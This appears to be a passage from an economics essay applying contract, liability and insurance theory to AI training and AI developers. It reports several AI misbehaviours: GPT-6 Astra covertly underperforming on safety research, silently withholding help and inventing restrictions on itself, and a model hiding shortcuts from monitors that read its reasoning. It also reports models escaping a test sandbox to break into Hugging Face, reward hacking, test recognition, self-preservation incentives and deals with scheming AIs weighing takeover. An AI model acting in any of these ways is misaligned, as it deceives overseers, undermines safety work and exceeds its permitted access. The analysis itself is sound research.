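Much of the earlier theory does not apply here because a score costs the developer nothing to award. She pays no information rent or risk premium, and limited liability does not stop her from giving a very low score. Like the sub-agents discussed earlier, the AI model can't decline the offer, so she has no participation constraint. The measurement problem remains, because rewarding one part of a task can still draw the AI model away from the parts that the grader misses, as in the multitask model.

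After training, a model acts on the dispositions its training scores left behind, which are hard to predict from the scores alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with different results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. An economist who knew only the rewards could have predicted the cheating, but not how far the bad behavior would extend beyond the graded tasks.

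*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) proposes the simpler assumption that an AI agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of the task. The paper acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider, but argues that the agent may have the provider's goals by design or absorb them in training. Its example is Claude Code, a programming agent that became more frugal after its maker changed how it sets its level of effort. The assumption is reasonable for behaviour that the provider wants and can measure, but less useful when a model acts against its developer's wishes.

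Unlike an employer, the developer can give the same model the same task many times without the model remembering earlier attempts. If a landlord could test a roofer this way on ten identical roofs, a careful roofer would keep at least six dry about 97 per cent of the time, and a careless one less than 1 per cent of the time. A single roof gives much weaker evidence of the roofer's care. The developer can also read the model's written reasoning.

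Both methods work less well if the model can recognise a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest model notices when it is being tested much more often than its predecessors did. The legal scholar Noam Kolt raises a broader objection in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He finds the vocabulary of agency useful for describing problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty, but thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties may all fail with systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. A developer who repeats a task ten times learns little about one unusual decision among millions.

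### A reward function as a contract with gaps

The contracts in earlier sections specify a payment for every outcome the principal can observe. Real contracts do not cover every situation. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who should decide what happens in the situations a contract leaves out, and they argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in those cases.

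Suppose a roofer and a building firm both need a lifting machine. The roofer can learn to use it well, and the firm can look for customers, but they can't specify either effort in a contract. Learning that adds *a* dollars of value costs the roofer *a*²/2,000 dollars. If the firm owns the machine, his skill is worthless until they agree on terms, so he expects to keep half of what it adds. He chooses *a* = 500, which creates 375 dollars after costs. If he owns the machine, he keeps the full value, so he chooses *a* = 1,000, which creates 500 dollars after costs.

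The firm's incentive changes in the opposite direction. Suppose the firm's efforts cost as much as the roofer's but add only half as much value. The firm then creates 125 dollars if it owns the machine and about 94 if it does not. The roofer should own the machine, because the total is about 594 dollars if he does and 500 if the firm does. In general, ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more.

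Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat a reward function as an incomplete contract. Their opening example is a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race. The designers had not foreseen this, and limited foresight is also a standard reason for gaps in contracts between people. As with those contracts, a designer may also leave a gap because filling it would take more work than it seems worth, because she does not know how to reward what she wants, or because she prefers to wait until she knows more.

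No one can fill every gap in a language model's contract because there are too many possible cases. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a complete contract as one that assigns the right score to every pair of input and output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies. A designer must therefore use a rule that generalises, and human values are hard to translate into such a rule even when she knows which cases to consider.

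Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economics to suggest that a designer could reward an AI system for the wider results of its work, just as selling the firm to the agent makes him care about its profit. A program that labels photographs on a social network might be scored partly on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. They also recommend weaker rewards for the parts of a task that are easy to measure. A self-driving car rewarded for the full value of every minute saved may learn to drive uncooperatively, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score.

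The first recommendation replaces one incomplete measure with another. A company can raise revenue without giving people what they value, and even in ways that harm them. Revenue is also weak evidence of how well the program labels, because a network's revenue in any month would be almost the same whether the labels were good or bad. This noise means that the developer needs many more attempts before training can distinguish good labels from bad ones, even though the program is not risk-averse as a worker might be.

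The paper also makes more speculative suggestions about future systems that might resist changes to their goals. One draws on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent has less reason to gather information if he expects a well-informed principal to overrule him. Human oversight could therefore reduce a system's incentive to learn useful things or share them. Another suggestion is to treat requests for human input as a signal. A system whose goals differ greatly from ours loses more by letting a person decide, so its willingness to ask might show that it is well aligned. But the paper concedes that a system could ask only about decisions on which it has nothing to lose. A third suggestion is to plan for the designer eventually wanting to replace the reward function. The original function sets the terms of any later change, much as an old contract determines what one party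 must pay the other to accept a new one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main recommendation from contract law. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, while a person with the same written contract will walk around it because courts and custom add implied terms to the contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count them as losses. They don't want designers to install a fixed list of norms, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred.

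An important objection to comparing AI systems with workers is that a worker arrives with his own interests, while a designer chooses what an AI system will pursue, so the designer and the system should be on the same side. One reply is that their interests conflict as soon as the reward function differs from what people want, even if the system is too simple to scheme. This reply is sound for systems that pursue their scores. It is less clear whether it holds for models that, like Anthropic's experimental version of Claude, behave differently when no grader is apparent.

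Part of the research problem has become easier since 2018, because language models learn a great deal about social norms from their training text and can usually explain why a mover should avoid the vase. But a model that can explain a norm can still give it the wrong weight, and it can also add a term to its instructions that its principal never wanted.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

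In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

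A small model shows why a larger penalty would not have solved the problem. Let honest work score 1 and let a shortcut add g. The penalty is k if the reasoning mentions the shortcut, and leaving it out of the reasoning lowers the score by h, because the model works less well when it does not write out its plan. The average scores are then

honest work: 1

open shortcut: 1 + g − k

silent shortcut: 1 + g − h.

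Suppose honest work scores 1 and a shortcut adds g to that score, minus a penalty k if the agent takes it openly or a smaller or larger deduction h if the agent takes it silently. Honest work scores highest only if both k and h are greater than g. If g = 0.3 and h = 0.1, the open shortcut scores highest without a penalty, at 1.3. A penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 1.1, so the silent shortcut scores highest, at 1.2. Raising the penalty to 10 doesn't change this, because the penalty lowers only the open shortcut's score.

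The value of h probably depends on the task. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If h were 0.5 on a hard task, a penalty of more than 0.3 would make honest work the best option. On easy tasks, the developer would do better to reduce g by repairing the grader. Google uses its monitors in roughly this way. According to its safety report, the monitors' findings help it harden training environments, but it avoids training directly against the monitors.

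Contract theory predicts the direction of this result. Baker's point about imperfect measures applies because the penalty fell on mentions of shortcuts, while the developer cared about the shortcuts themselves. Written reasoning also loses some of its value as a signal once the score depends on it, because an AI model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Holmström's informativeness principle would favor basing pay on written reasoning, since it is informative about a hidden action, but his model assumes that the probability of each signal given the action is fixed.

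This result could have been predicted from earlier evidence as well as from theory. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches the model to hide its intent. Deriving Google's percentages from the theory would have required estimates of g and h.

### Work that a model quietly left undone

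In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described an investigation into behavior that is harder to explain. That August, OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, was adding needless steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days, then moved quickly after the researchers switched to another model.

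*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the main experiment. OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

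OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what accounted for the gap:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore occurs alongside ethical doubt, although the doubt may be a symptom of whatever lowered the effort rather than its cause. Some of the tasks could well raise such doubts. In one case, Astra left a bug unfixed because the repair would have helped train a model to evade monitoring, and it did not tell the researcher. In another, it omitted a grader's reasoning from exported data and decided not to mention the omission.

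Records of employees' ordinary use support the same conclusion. In 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of requests about capabilities, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so. These figures may be too low because they count only decisions that Astra wrote down.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan, though it cannot rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. Marcus Williams, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, offers the simpler explanation that the model finds the tasks suspect but does not want to refuse openly. This fits the finding that instructions to be careful widened the gap by half.

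OpenAI has not identified what in training caused the gap. IT之家 reports that it grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. On certain tests, one of the graders scored covert withholding higher than open refusal or complete work. Training on one set of examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. The gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted the parameter changes associated with those examples, but this is not a normal training step, and other experiments did not show that the examples alone were responsible.

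Contract theory can easily describe Astra's behaviour as hidden action, but it would not have predicted the experiment's result. The two versions of each task required the same work, so a standard agent would have put the same effort into both. An economist could assume that safety research carries a private cost for the agent, but she would have no reason to do so before seeing the data, and she could choose that cost to fit any gap in effort. The theory explains the result better if the faulty grader turns out to be the cause, because training will produce whatever behaviour the grader scores highly.

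Giving partial credit for open refusal might discourage a model from doing superficial work, and this could be tested. Suppose that, after earlier training, a model almost never does complete work on tasks it has doubts about. Reinforcement learning then mainly compares superficial work with open refusal, because those are what the model tries. If superficial work scores 0.4 and refusal scores 0, the model learns to do superficial work. Scoring refusal at 0.5 would make it refuse openly instead, while a model that could finish the work would still earn 1 by doing so. However, a model with less than an even chance of success on a hard but harmless task would learn to refuse that too.

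### Do language models respond to incentives?

Google and OpenAI studied how training had affected their models. Other researchers offer a trained model a payoff and see whether its behaviour changes. An early example is *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), in which Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an online shopping task with conflicting objectives. The models' choices varied with what each party knew, and their earlier training sometimes led them to act against the wishes of the user they were shopping for. Both models are now obsolete, but the problem of a model having more than one principal remains.

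In 2025, Kirshner and colleagues had language models play both sides of a repeated moral hazard game. According to Malenfant's summary, the principals chose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and the agents chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and models that deliberated more behaved more as equilibrium theory predicts. By contrast, in a 2007 experiment by Ernst Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt, most human principals preferred to promise a bonus they were free not to pay, and many of them paid it.

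These games show that models can take payoffs into account when they choose between options, as Malenfant's own experiment did for some models, but not that promising a model a reward will improve its work. Su tested this in 240 runs, using two models and 60 tasks typical of a personal assistant. Mentioning incentives in the prompts had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), but giving the models more resources did. On the hardest group of tasks, a policy that could assign a stronger model or more computation raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

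If an expensive attempt costs 4.8 times as much as a cheap one and always succeeds, it gives more successes per dollar only on tasks where the cheap attempt's chance of success is below 1/4.8, or about 0.21. Su's model gives the same threshold. Above it, a user who chooses the expensive attempt pays more per success in exchange for reliability.

Su's explanation is that words in a prompt do not change what the model can do or receive. He defines an incentive as something that the principal controls, that depends on verified results and that the agent can use. Few of the bonuses users promise in prompts meet this definition. But more computation would help a model even if it had no interest in earning it, so the experiment shows that resources are useful, not that rewards motivate the model. A small effect of wording could also easily go undetected in 240 runs.

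Even if a model works harder when offered pay, it may be imitating people who would, since its training text includes many examples of them. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses a design that can separate this imitation from a response to the pay itself. It independently varies whether the model is offered money for each correct answer and whether it is asked to simulate a human, and compares both with a neutral prompt.

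### Promises that no court will enforce

The bonus contracts in these experiments rest on a promise. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract when the prospect of future dealings is what makes the parties keep their word. Suppose a landlord hires the same roofer every year and promises him a bonus b after a dry winter. Once the winter is over, she saves b by breaking her promise. If he then stops trusting her, she loses V, the value to her of a continuing relationship, in every later year. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars to her now, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends. She will keep the promise only if

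b ≤ δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1 − δ).

In the earlier example, the bonus needed to induce careful work was about 333 dollars. If the landlord pays it, she keeps an average of 0.8 × (1,000 − 333) ≈ 533 dollars a year. If the roofer no longer trusts her, he seals the crack and she keeps 200. The difference, V, is also about 333 dollars, so her promise is credible only if δ is at least one half. If δ is only 0.4 because she is likely to sell the building soon, the largest bonus she can credibly promise is about 261 dollars, too little to induce careful work. Jonathan Levin proved a general version of this limit in 2003.

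The agent must care about the future too. A model that starts each task with no memory cannot gain from a promise about next month. Su studies assistants that keep the same identity, memory and record for months, and treats δ, the weight the agent gives to the future, as a design choice. Better memory and continuity raise δ, and replacing the assistant sets it to zero. In his model, stronger verification and larger bonuses reduce the δ needed to sustain high effort. But an assistant that works well because it values its own continuation also has a reason to resist replacement. Su recognises that his design must limit this incentive for self-preservation, which is one of the things AI developers most want to avoid.

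### Deals with AI systems

Some researchers propose making promises to AI systems whose goals may differ from ours. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a conflict in which people and a powerful AI system each fear that the other will strike first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to war. They argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts and hold property, so that each side gains from continued trade. The argument has the same form as the landlord's promise. If attacking would bring a one-time gain of 10 and trade is worth 1 a year, peace holds only if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

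In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose making deals with an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals but cannot yet overpower its developers. The developers would offer the system something it wants in return for revealing its misalignment or doing honest work on safety.

The offer has to satisfy an incentive constraint, which means that the system must expect to gain more by accepting than by waiting. Suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100 and thinks its chance of success is 1 per cent, so that waiting is worth 1. A payment that it values at 10 is enough if it thinks the chance that the developers will keep their word is above 10 per cent. If its chance of success were 20 per cent, waiting would be worth 20, and even a certain payment of 10 would be too little. Such deals are therefore most promising with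 early systems, which can also do the least harm by refusing.

The main difficulty in offering to pay an AI system to reveal itself is making the offer credible. Developers regularly test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. No court would hold the developers to an agreement with a program, and once a system has revealed itself, they could keep the money and retrain it. They might still pay because later systems may read about how they treated this one. If the payment costs 10 million dollars and a reputation for honesty is worth 2 million a year, paying is worthwhile only if the developers' annual discount factor δ is at least 5/6. A company that may not survive for long, or that expects its future systems to be trustworthy anyway, has less reason to protect its reputation. It could instead put the money in a trust under someone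 else's control, but this would work only if the system believed the trust was real.

Paying for confessions also creates a problem of hidden information. A harmless system might falsely confess to collect the payment, particularly if it could give the money to a cause it favours. The developers would therefore have to pay only for evidence they could check, such as a hidden flaw the system had left in its work, but this would give the system a reason to leave flaws.

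One objection to Salib and Goldstein's broader proposal is that if AI systems can own property, one with hostile goals could use its earnings to buy computing time or pay people to help it. Another is that trade protects the weaker side only while it has something the stronger side wants. If AI systems eventually did everything more cheaply than people could, the yearly gain from trade might fall below what a system could get by taking human resources. The comparison used to predict peace would then predict conflict.

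Both proposals also assume that an AI system has stable goals that a payment could serve. The evidence is mixed. Some models choose between stated payoffs almost exactly as the incentive constraint predicts. But there is no clear evidence that Su's models worked better when promised a reward, and Astra's effort changed with the names and comments in a file. Before making a deal with such a system, a developer would have to find out its goals, and the system would have reason to misreport those too if the answer affected its pay.

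## Liability and insurance for AI developers

An AI developer's safety testing is a hidden action, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the company tested a model thoroughly before releasing it. If the model causes an accident, many of the victims may have no contract with the company. Society is the principal in this case, and liability law takes the place of a contract by setting what the developer pays after an accident.

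### What a court must observe

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a firm that chooses how much care to take. Care that costs x lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the average harm. The firm should therefore add care until the last dollar of it prevents one dollar of harm on average.

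Suppose extra care costs a developer $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the care is worth the cost.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was. Taking care then saves the developer $100 million on average, so it takes care without anyone checking. A court only has to establish that the developer caused the harm and how large it was. This works like selling the firm to the agent, and likewise requires an agent who can pay.

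Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than it should have. A careful developer owes nothing even if an accident happens, so taking care now saves it $200 million on average. But the court has to find out how careful the developer was and decide how careful it should have been, which means estimating the costs and probabilities in the example.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in which projects they encourage. Suppose a model is worth $120 million, all of which the developer earns. Care costs $40 million and the remaining risk costs society $100 million, so the project should not go ahead. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $20 million and drops the project. Under negligence, it goes ahead because it takes care, pays no damages and makes $80 million.

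A series of breaches in July 2026 made the choice between these rules more urgent. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they had inferred the test answers were stored.

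Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. The law imposes strict liability on such activities because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability for AI would mean that judges and juries didn't have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care means for an AI developer. Porcaro acknowledges that the argument faces an obstacle because courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical harm rather than of stolen data or lost money. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, Gabriel Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for only some AI harms. They would ease the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars.

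Both rules depend on someone tracing the harm to the developer. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week later. If victims could trace only a third of accidents, care would save the developer in the example about $33 million under strict liability, less than the $40 million that care costs.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, although OpenAI protects customers against copyright claims. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $1 million. These terms do not bind people outside the contract, who can still sue for the full harm.

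### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell calls a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. Suppose the developer has only $2 billion. Strict liability then costs it an average of $40 million if it does not take care and $20 million if it does. Since taking care costs $40 million and saves the developer only $20 million, the developer does not take care, even though doing so would prevent an average of $100 million of harm. This is the limited liability of the formal model, where the largest possible penalty is the developer's assets.

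| Developer's assets | Average saving from care under strict liability | Average saving from care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $80 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million |

The developer needs $4 billion in assets before taking care is worthwhile under strict liability, but only $2 billion under negligence. Shavell proves in general that the problem of limited assets is less severe under negligence, because proper care eliminates liability under that rule but only makes it less likely under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money rather than effort. Money spent on care is no longer available to victims, but in this example that would change the developer's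 calculation by only $0.4 million, too little to reverse the ranking.

Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers would cover one company for at most about $20 billion, and argues that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves. Smaller start-ups could not, since much of their value lies in software and in employees who can leave. For the largest companies, Trout thinks other problems matter more than inability to pay, including the race for market share, overconfidence, and rivals benefiting from safety research they did not pay for. Even these companies could not pay the full damages from a large enough catastrophe, and no one could collect damages after human extinction.

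One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out firms that ought to operate. A $4 billion minimum would exclude a developer with $2 billion in assets, even if its project were worth $500 million and care and the remaining risk would cost $140 million. The government could also regulate care directly or make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries.

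### What insurance does to care

Another remedy is compulsory insurance. Suppose the developer with $2 billion must insure against the full $10 billion at a premium equal to the expected claim. An insurer that can observe the developer's care will charge $200 million without care and $100 million with it. The developer takes care because doing so now saves it $100 million in premiums.

The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily unless it disliked risk. The premium and care together would cost it $140 million, while going without insurance or care would cost it $40 million on average. Four fifths of the premium would pay for harm that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims.

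If the insurer cannot observe how careful the developer is, the developer pays the same premium either way and has no reason to take care. The insurer expects this and charges $200 million. Full insurance can therefore make accidents more likely, since an uninsured developer with $5 billion would take care under strict liability to save $50 million, but a fully insured one would not. Requiring insurance would still discourage projects that are worth less than the harm they risk, because the developer pays for that harm in advance through the premium.

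Insurance spreads risk, but it also leads developers to take less care unless the insurer counteracts this. The insurer can inspect a developer's work, charge more when it finds signs of danger, refuse claims from a developer that broke the terms of the policy, or leave part of the loss with the developer.

### Why policies have deductibles

A deductible is a fixed amount that the insured pays after an accident before the insurer pays the rest. Holmström derived it in 1979 from his condition for the best wage,

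1/u′(t) = λ + μ fₐ/f,

where t is now the wealth that the insured ends up with. Let p(a) be the probability of an accident when care is a, and let g(x) be the distribution of the loss x if an accident happens. Suppose care affects whether there is an accident but not how large the loss is. The probability of no accident is 1 − p(a), and the probability density of a loss x is p(a)g(x). The ratio fₐ/f is then

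no accident: −p′(a)/(1 − p(a))

loss of x: p′(a)g(x)/(p(a)g(x)) = p′(a)/p(a).

Care lowers the chance of an accident, so p′(a) is negative, and the ratio is positive if nothing happens and negative after an accident. Because g(x) cancels, a large loss is no stronger evidence of carelessness than a small one. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore leave the insured worse off by the same amount after any accident, and that amount is the deductible. Making the insured pay more for larger losses would expose the insured to extra risk without giving it a better reason to be careful.

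If care also limits the damage, the insured should generally bear more of the loss when it is larger. For instance, a developer that monitors its models closely may be able to shut one down before it does much harm. Kenneth Arrow justified deductibles even without moral hazard, in a model where insurers add their own costs to the premium.

In the example, care reduces the chance of paying the deductible by 1 percentage point. For care to be worth $40 million to a nearly risk-neutral developer, the deductible would have to be about $4 billion. A developer with $2 billion could not pay that deductible, so its insurer would have to rely on inspection or on premiums that depend on care.

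### The market in 2026

Insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to cover. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, and found that businesses are adopting AI quickly while insurers cover it unevenly. Some insurers exclude AI, some cover it explicitly and others do not mention it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that over 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither include nor exclude them.

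New forms let insurers remove some of this cover. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, explains that one form excludes bodily injury as well as advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes only advertising and personal injury. Some insurers have written their own versions. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose cover because of an unproven allegation.

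A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counted 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by the middle of the year. That figure overstates how many policies have changed, because some insurers have filed exclusions they do not yet plan to use. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will recommend that clients avoid any insurer that imposes these exclusions.

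Explicit AI cover is available, but in small amounts. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. CSIS reports that OpenAI has secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that no one sells it. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic has also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

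The shortage of insurance does not necessarily make developers careless. A company with $100 billion and a $300 million policy would still pay 97 per cent of a $10 billion loss itself. The shortage is more serious for victims of smaller companies. It also leaves insurers with little money at stake, and so little reason to study a developer's work closely.

Insurers also lack good evidence of how careful a developer is. The broker Gallagher Re, cited in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, argues that standard tests of AI models measure performance rather than behaviour and cannot predict losses. If careful and careless developers earn the same scores, those scores have a likelihood ratio of 1 and do not help insurers set premiums.

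Insurance may not cover all of a developer's liability. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that an errors and omissions policy generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the insured. A developer under strict liability could owe damages without having done anything wrong, and such a policy might not cover the damages.

### One failure and thousands of claims

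Insurers find it much easier to cover many separate accidents than one that affects everyone. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI system. Claims would total $100 million in an average year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so an insurer with $130 million can pay every claim in nearly all years.

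Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once in one year out of a hundred. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay them in the bad year. If holding reserves costs 5 per cent a year, the extra reserves cost nearly $500 million annually. The insurer would have to collect premiums of about six times average annual claims.

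Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by aicentral, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They worry instead about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. RAND identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

Even a careful customer can do little to prevent a fault in the underlying model. The customer's insurer could charge less for using a safer model, which would give developers a reason to build one, but the insurer would need to know which model was safer.

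### Insurers as private regulators

Some people think insurers can do this job. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point out that an insurer profits by measuring risk accurately and reducing it. Their first example is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. American insurers later funded laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute whose ratings influenced the design of safer cars.

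Two of the three authors, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and the third, Cristian Trout, was a consultant to it. They also selected examples of insurers' successes, which cannot show how often insurers fail.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, insurers may also have helped to finance the criminals. Riedenstein (2025) is more positive in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, crediting insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication a standard precaution. Both accounts could be right, since an insurer can check whether a client uses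 multi-factor authentication much more easily than whether it exercises good judgement.

In his longer article, Trout accepts that insurance does not always reduce harm and that the AI market is unlikely to produce the kind that does by itself. He recommends that the government require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut it, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would share their losses. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because the developer would still bear the risk.

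Stricter insurers could also discourage honesty. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might sometimes use a company's internal report of a safety problem to deny cover to the company's executives. This might make executives more careful, but it would also give them a reason not to put problems in writing.

### A government backstop

If insurers cannot cover the largest losses, the government could pay the portion above a set amount. The United States has had such a backstop for terrorism since 2002. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic AI losses, mainly so that businesses can keep adopting AI.

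A free government backstop would weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose the law capped the developer's liability for a $10 billion loss at $2 billion and the government paid the rest. A developer with $100 billion would then save only $20 million by taking care, the same as one with $2 billion. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the AI industry oppose shielding developers from liability because the threat of damages makes them manage risk properly.

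The government could restore the incentive by charging the developer a fee equal to the average cost of its promise, which would be $160 million without care and $80 million with it. Care would then save the developer $80 million in fees and $20 million in damages, again the full $100 million. But the government would have to observe care and estimate the probabilities, just as a private insurer would.

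In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme of this kind that would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. A scoring method would reward honest answers, and the fees would help pay for safety research. A developer could still lower its fee by understating its own risk, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that saving.

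The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power stations at a price operators could afford. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident exhausts it, all operators contribute to a second layer of cover. The law limits their total liability. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

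In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses this example to argue that developers of the most advanced models should have strict but limited liability for catastrophes, along with compulsory insurance. The developer alone would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue and insurers would know whom to inspect. The drawback is that other businesses would have less to fear from using a model recklessly.

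CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, all under one federal regulator, and a nuclear accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and officials would have to decide which of those losses belonged to the same event. This objection is weaker for a scheme limited to the few companies that build the most advanced models, although the victims would still be widely scattered.

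The nuclear scheme shows that a government can make insurance available for a rare catastrophe before insurers have much experience to help them price it. It is weaker evidence that insurance makes an industry safer, because federal inspectors also supervised the reactors.

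## Audits, safety tests and reporting duties for AI developers

Governments can also act before an accident, by requiring developers to follow safety procedures and report problems. New York, California and Illinois have passed such laws for companies that build the most powerful models. A developer that cares only about its average profit will obey a rule if

p × F ≥ g,

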